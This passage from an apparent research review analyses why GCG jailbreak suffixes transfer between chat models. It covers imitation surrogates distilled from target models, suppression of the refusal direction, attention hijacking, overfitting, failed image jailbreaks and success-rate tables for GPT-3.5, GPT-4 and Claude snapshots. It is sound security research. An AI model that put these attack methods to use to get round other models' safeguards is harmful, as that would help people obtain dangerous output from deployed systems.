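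Model family is another likely confounder. In 57 of the 190 pairs, both models come from the same family. Angell pointed out that these pairs tend to have higher similarity, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same data or distilled one from the other. Shared training could make two models represent text alike and also give them the same weaknesses, without the similar representations causing the shared weaknesses.

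The choice of layer probably also makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. Angell and colleagues measured activations four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth best predicted transfer in the same results they used to calculate the correlation.

### Three distillations

The researchers tested whether making two models more alike makes jailbreaks transfer better, because a correlation can't show this. They chose three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, the teacher was also the target of the attack, and the student was the surrogate.

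The teacher answered Alpaca's 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student learned to reproduce the answers in a single pass through the data. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training. The teacher received no requests from the harmful set, so the student had no examples of the teacher refusing or complying with such requests.

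| Teacher | Student | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

The rise in the last pair means that the two models shared, on average, about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors before the training and about 59 after it. Most of the change came early, and similarity leveled off well before the end of the data. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity. The researchers suggest that such models are already about as alike as their sizes allow, since developers often distill the small versions from larger ones or train both on the same data.

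Vicuna, by contrast, probably learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals. If the weaknesses of Angell's students really became more like their teachers', imitation can help an attacker even when the student doesn't copy its teacher's refusals.

### Old jailbreaks and new suffixes

The researchers measured transfer in two ways. In the first test, they took the same 10,329 prompts as before, selected those whose strength on the student was above a threshold, and averaged their success on the teacher. This transfer score rose during distillation in all three pairs, at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

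Angell and colleagues report the scores only in charts, but the charts' scales show roughly how large the gains could be. The scales run from about 0.9 to 1 for one pair, 0.55 to 0.75 for another, and 0.5 to 0.82 for the third. The gain was therefore at most about 0.1 in the first pair, where nearly every strong jailbreak already worked on the teacher, and at most about 0.2 and 0.3 in the others. The gain at any single threshold may be smaller, because each scale also has to cover the differences between thresholds.

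In this test, training changed the student, and with it the selection of prompts that counted as strong. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so each prompt worked on the teacher exactly as well as before. The claim in the paper's introduction that jailbreaks made for the student "become more effective on the teacher" therefore cannot be true of this test.

Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student before training, and their average success on the teacher is 0.6. After training, the student resists 50 of them, mostly ones that the teacher also resists. The remaining 50 have an average success of 0.8 on the teacher. The transfer score has risen by 0.2, although no prompt has become better at breaking the teacher.

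Such a rise in the transfer score could mean that the student now shares its teacher's weaknesses, as the researchers conclude. But it could also mean that the student became harder to break in general, so that only the most powerful jailbreaks still work on it, and those tend to work on every model. In that case, the score would rise just as much for a target the student had never imitated.

The second test is more relevant to the 2023 attack. The researchers used a version of GCG to optimize new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes optimized after distillation transferred better in all three pairs and at every threshold.

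The scores were much lower than in the first test, however. These are the highest values marked on the charts' scales:

| Student | Teacher attacked | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | Gemma-2 27B | 0.1 |

Each score is the average of the best of ten responses, so a score near 0.1 means that most suffixes failed on Gemma-2 27B in all ten tries. The distilled student's suffixes may have scored several times as high as the original's, but the absolute gain cannot have been much more than 0.1. Similarity rose the most for this pair, so a large rise in similarity doesn't guarantee a high rate of transfer, though Gemma may just be harder to break than the other two teachers.

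Two details of the second test could have exaggerated the gains. The researchers attacked the "best checkpoint" of each distilled student, a version saved during training, but did not explain what made it the best. If they chose the version whose suffixes transferred best, some of the improvement comes from that choice. They also searched for suffixes that would make the model produce text written by the distilled student. If they used the same text when attacking the original student, that search was harder, because the text was less typical of that model.

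### A student with the wrong teacher

The 2025 paper shows that students became better surrogates after fine-tuning on their targets' answers. Its most important gap is that it reports no student trained on an unrelated teacher, so it doesn't show that the answers had to come from those targets.

Fine-tuning on 52,000 answers changes a model in many ways, some of which don't depend on which model wrote the answers. The student might represent instructions more the way chatbots generally do. It might also lose some of its quirks, so that a suffix search relies less on features other models lack. Either change would make the student a better surrogate for many targets.

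Comparing surrogates trained on different teachers would fill this gap. The existing students could provide part of the answer without further training, because the one trained on Llama-3.1 8B's outputs could also serve as a surrogate for Gemma-2 27B, which it never imitated.

For the distillations within the Llama family, the paper reports only similarity results, but transfer results would have provided a different check. Similarity barely changed in those runs, so if representation similarity is what makes jailbreaks transfer, transfer should have barely changed too. A clear rise in transfer would have pointed to some other effect of the training.

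For the three main pairs, transfer and similarity both rose during training, but transfer did not closely track similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because it would account for almost any mismatch between similarity and transfer.

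The 2025 version claims that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version accepted at ICLR in 2026, says that increasing similarity through distillation "systematically increases transfer". The experiment supports the claim that the training as a whole made the students better surrogates in these three pairs, but it can't separate the effect of similarity from the effects of everything else the training changed.

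The researchers acknowledge that they tested only three pairs, with one pass through the data, one set of training settings, and one kind of newly optimized attack. All three teachers were also open models that the researchers ran themselves, without hidden instructions or company filters, and they attacked the same version that had written the training answers. Someone imitating ChatGPT in 2023 could not count on any of these conditions.

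### DistilLlama2-7B

Meade and colleagues had tried something similar a year earlier, to find out whether a model that imitates a robust teacher becomes robust too. Their teacher was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been very hard to break with GCG. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on the teacher's answers to questions from ShareGPT and called the result DistilLlama2-7B.

The student, DistilLlama2-7B, learned to refuse harmful requests almost as reliably as its teacher. Across five sets of harmful requests without a suffix, the student gave one harmful response, for an average rate of 0.20%, and its teacher gave none. By this measure, the student was safer than the preference-optimized Starling-beta, which averaged 1.02%.

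DistilLlama2-7B did not inherit its teacher's resistance to adversarial suffixes. GCG achieved a high success rate on it within the first few steps of the search. The student had learned from the teacher's answers to refuse plain requests but not requests with a suffix, and the same is probably true of Vicuna.

An attacker cares more about whether suffixes found on the student work on the teacher. Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on 21 surrogates or sets of surrogates, including DistilLlama2-7B. They report almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, even from the best surrogate, excluding suffixes optimized on that model itself, so imitating the target gave DistilLlama2-7B no useful advantage.

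This result is surprisingly poor because the conditions were close to ideal. The student had the same base model, size, and tokenizer as its teacher, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and was trained on a large set of the teacher's answers. The teacher also had weaknesses, since suffixes optimized directly on it had sometimes worked, but optimizing suffixes on the student did not find them.

One possible reason is that the student was too easy to jailbreak. On DistilLlama2-7B, the loss falls quickly once the search finds a suffix that defeats a shallow refusal. Nothing then pushes the search toward a suffix strong enough to jailbreak the teacher. If this is right, imitation models will be most useful against targets with shallow refusals, which may have included GPT-3.5 in 2023.

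The result also fits poorly with the theory that similar representations produce transfer. DistilLlama2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are fine-tuned from the same base model, so they probably represent harmless prompts similarly. This is nearly the case the listener described at Angell's talk. The result does not clearly refute the theory, because neither study measured the similarity of these two models. The pair's AUROC could also be high even if very few jailbreaks worked on the teacher.

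The safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat was strong enough to withstand GCG suffixes optimized on a model trained to imitate it, so better training can evidently help against at least this form of the attack. This counts against one of the conclusions that Angell and colleagues draw for defense. They argue that distillation leaves any safeguard trained into a model's weights open to attack, and that strengthening such safeguards cannot fix this. They recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, which may well be worthwhile.

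### What else harmless answers can carry

Angell's result depends on the idea that a teacher's harmless answers can change how a student behaves on harmful requests. Alex Cloud and colleagues provided separate evidence for this in 2025, in research on what is now called subliminal learning. They showed that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from training data with no visible connection to the trait. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Subliminal learning would therefore poorly explain transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, or transfer in Angell's three pairs, which all combined models from different families.

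In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much unwanted behavior passes to a student in this way. They changed the behavior of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by steering (adjusting a model's activations as it runs) at several strengths, then distilled students on harmless data alone. Varying the strength is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because a real effect should grow as the teacher's behavior becomes more extreme.

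The question is slightly different from Angell's. A student that becomes more willing to answer harmful requests has inherited a behavior, but a suffix optimized on that student may or may not work on its teacher. The distillation hypothesis depends on whether the suffix transfers.

### Closed targets

Fewer results exist for imitations of closed models. In 2023, Muhammad Shah and colleagues described LoFT, a method that fine-tunes surrogates to resemble the target more closely. They reported that it raised attack success by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. In 2024, Honglin Mu and colleagues trained a surrogate on harmless answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a method they called benign data mirroring, and reported attack success rates of up to 92% on the target.

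The 92% is a total success rate and the LoFT results are gains, so they can't be compared directly. The LoFT results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the target, since attackers gained a great deal on ChatGPT and almost nothing on Claude, much as in the original transfer experiment.

Zou and colleagues' paper also reports, in a caption, that suffixes from models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on closed models. Such an average can hide large differences between models, as the paper's main results show. Over the five commercial models, the better Vicuna suffix averaged 20.6% success and the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco together averaged 30.4%, but most of the gain came from Claude-1, and the rate on GPT-4 fell. The high average in the caption could likewise come mainly from Claude, mainly from GPT-3.5, or from a modest advantage on every model, and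 only the first of these would support the hypothesis.

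## What besides distillation can make a suffix transfer?

A suffix can transfer from a surrogate that does not imitate its target. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran GCG on Llama-2, which is not known to imitate ChatGPT. Their best suffix from Llama-2 worked on 50% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 54% for their best suffix from Vicuna.

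Researchers have proposed several other explanations for transfer. Some cover what a suffix does inside a model, and others cover why two models would react to the same suffix in the same way. Only some are alternatives to distillation.

### The best of 50

Huang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 50 AdvBench requests, which gave them 50 suffixes per surrogate. They tried every suffix on all 50 requests, scored the responses with a version of Llama Guard, and reported the most successful suffix for each pair of surrogate and target.

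The success rate of the best of 50 suffixes is evidently not very stable. A workshop abstract of the same research, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), gives higher rates than the 2025 paper for some models. The best suffix from Llama-2 worked on 92% of requests to Llama-2 itself in the abstract and 88% in the paper. On Mistral (an open model from a French company), suffixes from the same 50 reached 86% in the abstract, but 34% and 56% on two versions of the model in the paper. The rate on Vicuna was 56% in the abstract and 80% in the paper, and the rate on GPT-3.5 was 50% in both.

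Reporting the best of 50 suffixes for each target also makes transfer look stronger than it is. The best suffix can differ from target to target, and finding it requires sending each target 2,500 prompts. Even if all 50 suffixes were equally good, one would come out ahead by luck. If each worked on 10% of requests, independently, the luckiest would succeed on about ten of its 50 requests, or 20%. If each worked on 2%, the luckiest would reach about 8%.

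Luck alone therefore can't produce a rate of 50% from suffixes that are all weak. Some suffixes really are much better than others, although the search gives an attacker no sure way to tell which ones. The results on GPT-3.5 show how far apart the typical and the best suffixes are:

| Surrogate | Each suffix on the request it was made for | Best of 50 suffixes, on all 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2% | 50% |
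| Llama-3 | 10% | 50% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 24% | 92% |

The Llama-2 row involves even more selection than the others, because its 50% comes from the best of several batches of suffixes. For Llama-3, Huang and colleagues also tested a winning suffix on 50 requests they hadn't used to choose it, and it worked on 20% of them. Some of the drop from 50% could reflect a difference in how they picked the winner, but 20% is the better estimate of how often one suffix from Llama-3 would work on new requests.

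Vicuna has no clear advantage in this table, although it is the only surrogate known to imitate ChatGPT. Mistral 0.1 does far better, but it might be a partial imitator too, because its developers used public instruction datasets, which in 2023 often contained ChatGPT's answers. The two Llama models are a cleaner comparison, and they roughly match Vicuna. The comparison is an imperfect test of the 2023 hypothesis, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 several times since ChatGPT users posted the conversations used to train Vicuna.

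Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Guiding not Forcing* without selecting the most successful suffixes. They ran a slightly modified GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat three times and tested each resulting suffix on 200 requests. The success rate averaged 57.3% on GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across runs, but only 18.7% on Vicuna-7B, even though this version of Vicuna is built on Llama 2. GPT-3.5 seems to have been an easy target for suffixes from many sources, and that alone could account for much of the high success rate against it in 2023.

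### A common refusal signal

A suffix may transfer because the models represent refusal in similar ways. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction in the model's activations. They calculated a direction for each layer at several token positions, then kept the one that controlled refusal best.

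To test whether the model uses this direction, they erased it. If a is an activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

a′ = a − (a · r) r

In two dimensions, if the refusal direction r is (1, 0), the edit changes the activation (5, 2) to (0, 2). It removes the part along r and leaves the rest unchanged. With this edit at every layer, the models answered most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

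Arditi and colleagues then measured this refusal signal in a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests on their own, with an adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The signal was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment covers only one suffix on one model. They also mention an earlier result that seems to conflict with theirs, in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. A suffix would then stop the model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

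There is a gap between this finding and transfer. That 13 models each have a refusal direction doesn't explain why the same string of gibberish would suppress it in more than one of them. Sarah Ball, Niki Hasrati and colleagues looked at transfer directly in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and measured how far each suffix moved the model away from refusal:

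push = (activation for the request alone) · r − (activation for the request with the suffix) · r

A suffix's push is how far it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction, so a drop from 5 to 1 is a push of 4. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that scored low to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less, to a degree that depended on the model. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

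Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for success on new requests as well as on new models. A large push can explain success on new requests without explaining success on new models. They also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked better on the easier Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. That would make sense if a suffix has to push hard to overcome a well-trained refusal and the same push is more than enough for a weaker one.

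The best evidence linking the refusal signal to transfer between models comes from Huang and colleagues, who added a penalty to the search for suffixes that left the refusal signal active in Llama-3. On new requests, the success rate of the best suffix rose from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5, from 0% to 30% on GPT-4, and from 2% to 22% on its successor GPT-4o. The search used no internal signals from these three models. Huang and colleagues also changed the response that the search aimed for, so the penalty may not explain the entire increase. But suppressing refusal in one open model evidently can produce text that suppresses it in other models.

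### Attention drawn to the suffix

A few meaningless tokens may suppress the refusal signal by drawing attention away from the harmful request. Attention is how the language models discussed here move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, the model weights the earlier tokens and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B. These components normally put most of their weight on the harmful request, but when the suffix was present, they shifted that weight to the suffix.

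In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the effect on a larger scale, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. The most universal suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of the instructions.

Their main tool was a knockout experiment on 1,000 successful jailbreaks. One at a time, they blocked the routes by which information could leave the suffix, setting each route's attention weights to zero at every layer, and reran the model. If the jailbreak no longer worked, it had depended on that route.

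The jailbreaks depended far more on information passing from the suffix to a few fixed tokens than on any other route. Chat software places these tokens between the user's message and the model's reply to mark where the reply begins. Nearly every jailbreak failed when these tokens could not take in information from the suffix, but jailbreaks failed only occasionally when the route from the suffix to the opening words of the reply was cut.

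Ben-Tov and colleagues checked whether this happens only because the model needs the suffix to start with "Sure". They supplied the agreeable opening themselves and repeated the knockout. For most suffixes, cutting the route to the fixed tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks, so the suffix does more than produce that opening. They also copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one, and in most cases the failed jailbreak then succeeded.

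They measured how much of the attention output at the last fixed token came from the suffix:

dominance = (suffix's contribution · total output) / (total output · total output)

The dominance scores of all tokens in the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at one of the later layers correlated at 0.55 with the share of instructions on which the suffix worked, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

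Ben-Tov and colleagues found further evidence that the attention matters when they tested a defense that weakens the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the fixed tokens. On a set of prompts chosen to include failures, the defense reduced GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, to 16% on a Qwen model and to 24% on Llama 3.1, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

These experiments measure how well a suffix works across different requests to the model it was optimized on. They do not test whether a suffix that dominates attention in Gemma also does so in GPT-3.5. It plausibly would, since chat models generally have some marker before the reply, but the theory's account of transfer between models is still a conjecture.

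Attention and the refusal signal are probably parts of the same explanation. When a suffix takes up most of the attention, less information about the request reaches the tokens just before the reply. Those tokens then contain little sign of anything harmful, so the refusal signal stays weak and the model complies.

### Models trained on similar data

Research on image classifiers suggests why unrelated models might share weaknesses. Ball and colleagues summarize the main theories, including one from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 that different models learn similar "non-robust features". These patterns help predict the right label, but a small change to the image can alter them. Suppose a faint texture, invisible to people, is more common in photographs of cats. Classifiers trained on such photographs may all learn to use it to identify cats, so adding the texture to a picture of a dog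 may fool them all.

Earlier, Florian Tramèr and colleagues worked out conditions on the training data under which attacks transfer between simple models. Ambra Demontis and colleagues focused more on the models, particularly their complexity and the similarity of their gradients.

For chatbots, the equivalent of the faint texture would be a string that looks meaningless to people but tends to come before compliance in training text. If Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 both learned this association from web text, that would explain transfer from Llama-2 without any imitation. But nobody in the work described here has identified such a string. Similar training data also isn't enough for transfer, since Meade and colleagues found none between the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat they tested.

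### Instructions that any model can follow

Zou and colleagues noticed readable fragments in some GCG suffixes, and any model that follows instructions might obey them. In that case the surrogate would only help the search find a good instruction, and the choice of surrogate would hardly matter.

Readable attacks transferred better in tests by Huang and colleagues. With Llama-3 as the surrogate, the genetic version of AutoDAN worked on 72% of new requests to GPT-3.5 and 56% of those to GPT-4o, compared with 20% and 2% for GCG. But AutoDAN starts from a jailbreak that people wrote for ChatGPT, so its success may come more from their trial and error on the target than from the search on Llama-3.

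Readable fragments may help some GCG suffixes, but two other results suggest that the gibberish around them has an effect that plain instructions don't. In the 2023 experiment, telling GPT-3.5 to begin with "Sure, here's" raised its compliance only slightly. In Gemma 2, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that forceful handwritten instructions to cooperate drew much less attention than GCG suffixes did.

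### Why a suffix can fit its surrogate too closely

All of these explanations have to allow for the many suffixes that work only on the surrogate. A suffix overfits when much of its effect depends on the surrogate's peculiarities.

*Guiding not Forcing* attributes part of the problem to GCG's objective, which rewards one exact opening. A model that has stopped refusing may start its answer differently. Even the format of a numbered list varies between models. Llama 3 and Gemma put the step number in bold, while Llama 2 leaves it plain. If a suffix gets the model to comply in different words, the loss still penalizes the mismatch, and the search keeps changing the suffix until that model produces the exact wording, which does not help the suffix work on other models.

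Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch on Llama-3. When the model answered harmless questions in its own words, the loss on the first ten tokens was between 0.04 and 0.24. The loss on GCG's chosen opening stayed well above that range even after the suffix had jailbroken the model. When the researchers loosened the objective, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3% for suffixes from Llama-3 and from 20.5% to 49.9% for those from Llama-2.

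Less overfitting is one possible reason for these gains, but the suffixes also became stronger on the surrogates themselves. Dividing the average success on other models by the success on the surrogate gives a rough way to separate the two:

| Surrogate | Objective | Success on surrogate | Average on other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Strict | 31.5% | 18.4% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3 | Less strict | 85.2% | 50.3% | 0.59 |
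| Llama-2 | Strict | 50.8% | 20.5% | 0.40 |
| Llama-2 | Less strict | 77.8% | 49.9% | 0.64 |

With Llama-3 as the surrogate, transfer improved only in proportion to the suffixes' success on Llama-3 itself, so they may just have been better jailbreaks. With Llama-2, transfer improved by more than that, as expected if the strict objective had overfitted the suffixes to the surrogate. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for Llama-2 but weak for Llama-3.

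### Images that did not transfer

Attacks on models that accept images show how badly transfer can fail. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that answer questions about text and images. They used gradients to adjust an image until the model complied with harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were optimized against but had almost no effect on any other, even one that shared its language model or image-processing component. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still did not transfer to a ninth.

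The image jailbreak transferred only to near-copies of the model it was made for. On models that started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, it raised a score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

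They suggest that images give the search too much freedom. By their rough count, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes and 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of the size they used. The search can therefore easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of eight models at once, without finding anything that models have in common. This supports the overfitting account, and it suggests that the small number of possible suffixes, which makes text hard to optimize, also helps text attacks transfer.

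Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different reason. All language models read text, but each represents it differently internally. In the models they studied, a component converts an image into the language model's internal format, so they treat an image attack as a change to the representation. They illustrate the difference with two networks that give the same output for every input x. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of x. The second rotates both φ(x) and w by the same matrix Q.

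The two networks always give the same output for the same input, so an attack on the input x affects both equally. Adding δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ but the second's by w · (Qδ). If the rotation is random and the representation has 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, about 1.2% as large, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

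The experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit the idea, although real models are not random rotations of one another. Attacks they optimized as embeddings, with no corresponding text, mostly failed to transfer between language models. GCG suffixes transferred between models from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger when the models shared a language model. One objection is that classing images with internal representations is somewhat arbitrary, because pixels are also a common input and altered images transfer between ordinary classifiers.

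The image results also limit other explanations. A refusal signal in every model is not enough for transfer, because an attack also has to suppress that signal in a way that works on more than one model. The same applies to attention, which none of these image studies measured. Similar training data isn't enough either, since many of the models shared components and data. The results don't count against the idea that suffixes contain readable instructions, because an image of optimized noise has no words for another model to follow.

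The image attacks also failed to transfer between many pairs of models that are much more alike than Vicuna and GPT-3.5. If imitation helped suffixes transfer in 2023, it must have worked through something that text attacks can exploit and these image attacks could not.

### Rivals and mechanisms

Distillation is a proposed explanation for why two models have the same weakness. The refusal signal and attention concern what happens inside a model when a suffix works, so they are compatible with distillation. For example, Vicuna might have learned from ChatGPT's refusals to react to the same cues as ChatGPT, and a suffix that hides those cues from one model would then hide them from the other. Angell and colleagues propose a link between similar representations and transfer, which is also compatible with distillation.

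An overfitted suffix can also transfer. If it depends on the surrogate's quirks, it will still work on a target that shares them, and imitation is a good way to copy them. On this view, imitation makes overfitting less of an obstacle to transfer to the teacher, but not to other companies' models.

A suffix may transfer because it contains readable instructions, which should work on any model that follows instructions, whether or not the surrogate imitated it. It may also transfer because GPT-3.5 was simply easy to jailbreak. Similar training data is a third possible explanation, but whether it differs from distillation depends on which data matter. If ordinary web pages matter most, Llama-2 should be about as good a surrogate for GPT-3.5 as Vicuna is, which is what Huang and colleagues found. If the shared weakness comes from ChatGPT's answers, which are also training data, this explanation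 is a version of the distillation hypothesis.

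## How did success rates change as vendors patched and replaced their models?

Handwritten jailbreaks that OpenAI knew about had mostly stopped working by late 2023, but newly generated suffixes kept working on GPT-3.5. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers reported success rates of 6% to 57% for ordinary GCG suffixes on GPT-3.5, with no clear downward trend. GPT-4 was harder to attack this way, and Claude 2 was barely affected.

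These success rates come from three different tests that people often confuse. Trying an old suffix on a newer model shows whether the vendor has blocked that suffix. Repeating the original search and trying the suffixes it finds shows whether the model has become more resistant to the method. Trying suffixes from an improved search shows how well attacks now work against vendors' models, but a higher rate may only mean that the attack got better.

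### Blocking known jailbreaks

By August 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the published suffixes. In their public statements at the time, they promised stronger safeguards in general terms, but none said whether it had retrained a model, changed its hidden instructions or added a filter for the suffixes.

None of the later studies discussed here tried the 2023 suffixes on a series of dated snapshots, so none directly measures how well these fixes worked. The best substitute is a popular handwritten jailbreak called AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), which two groups tested on different snapshots. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) tested it on the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection of jailbreaks and standard tests for them, covers two later snapshots.

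| Snapshot | Requests answered with AIM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 31% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0% |

The two groups used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain a drop from 96% to zero. AIM worked on 90% of the *JailbreakBench* requests when the target was Vicuna, so those requests were not too hard for it. OpenAI most likely patched AIM because it was so popular, which is the explanation *JailbreakBench* gives.

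Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, compared handwritten jailbreaks with new suffixes on the same snapshots. They ran GCG on two sizes of Llama-2-Chat and two of Vicuna, then tried the suffixes on closed models. As their judge, they used a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to recognize attempts to comply. These are the success rates on their 200 standard requests, which resemble those in AdvBench:

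| Target | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | New GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16.5% | 25.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 35.0% | 2.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 7.0% | 1.5% | 21.0% |

OpenAI released the June snapshots about six weeks before the suffix attack became public and the November snapshots about three months after. New suffixes worked more often on both November models than on the June ones, which suggests that OpenAI had not found a general fix in that time.

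By November, handwritten jailbreaks had almost stopped working on GPT-3.5, even though the model had become much more willing to answer harmful requests made without one. Such requests succeeded 35.0% of the time when made directly, but only 2.7% of the time inside a well-known jailbreak. The model was evidently reacting to the jailbreaks themselves, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on them. A filter could have the same effect, but as far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, OpenAI's API had none.

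Suffixes succeeded more often on the November GPT-3.5 than on the June version because the model answered more requests in general, even plain ones. The gain from adding a suffix to a plain request fell from 29.1 percentage points in June to 20.8 in November. On GPT-4, that gain rose from 4.0 points to 14.0. With only 200 requests, the rise could partly be chance, and GPT-4 Turbo was a new model rather than a patched version. But neither pair of snapshots shows any sign that OpenAI had fixed the general weakness.

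### New suffixes from the original method

Four other groups tried newly generated GCG suffixes on dated model snapshots. *JailbreakBench* used Vicuna to generate a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) generated one suffix for many requests, using Vicuna and Guanaco as Zou and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, as did *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and both took their requests and judge from Mazeika and colleagues.

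The table lists results for plain GCG or a close variant, along with the 2023 rates for the suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco. Rows with the same letter use the same requests and judge, so they are the most comparable.

| Set | Source | Target snapshot | Surrogates | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5, version not stated | Vicuna, Guanaco | Refusal phrases | 47.4% |
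| A | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Refusal phrases | 29.1% |
| A | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Claude 2 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Refusal phrases | 1.8% |
| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 45.6% |
| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 55.8% |
| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 14.0% |
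| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 21.0% |
| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 2 | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 1.2% |
| B | Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2, Vicuna | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 15.6% |
| C | *JailbreakBench*, 2024 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Vicuna | Llama 3 70B | 47% |
| C | *JailbreakBench*, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Vicuna | Llama 3 70B | 4% |
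| D | Liao and Sun, 2024 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Several, combined | 6% |
| D | Liao and Sun, 2024 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Several, combined | 12% |
| D | Liao and Sun, 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 | Vicuna, Guanaco | Several, combined | 0% |
| B | Yang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Llama 2 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | 57.3% |
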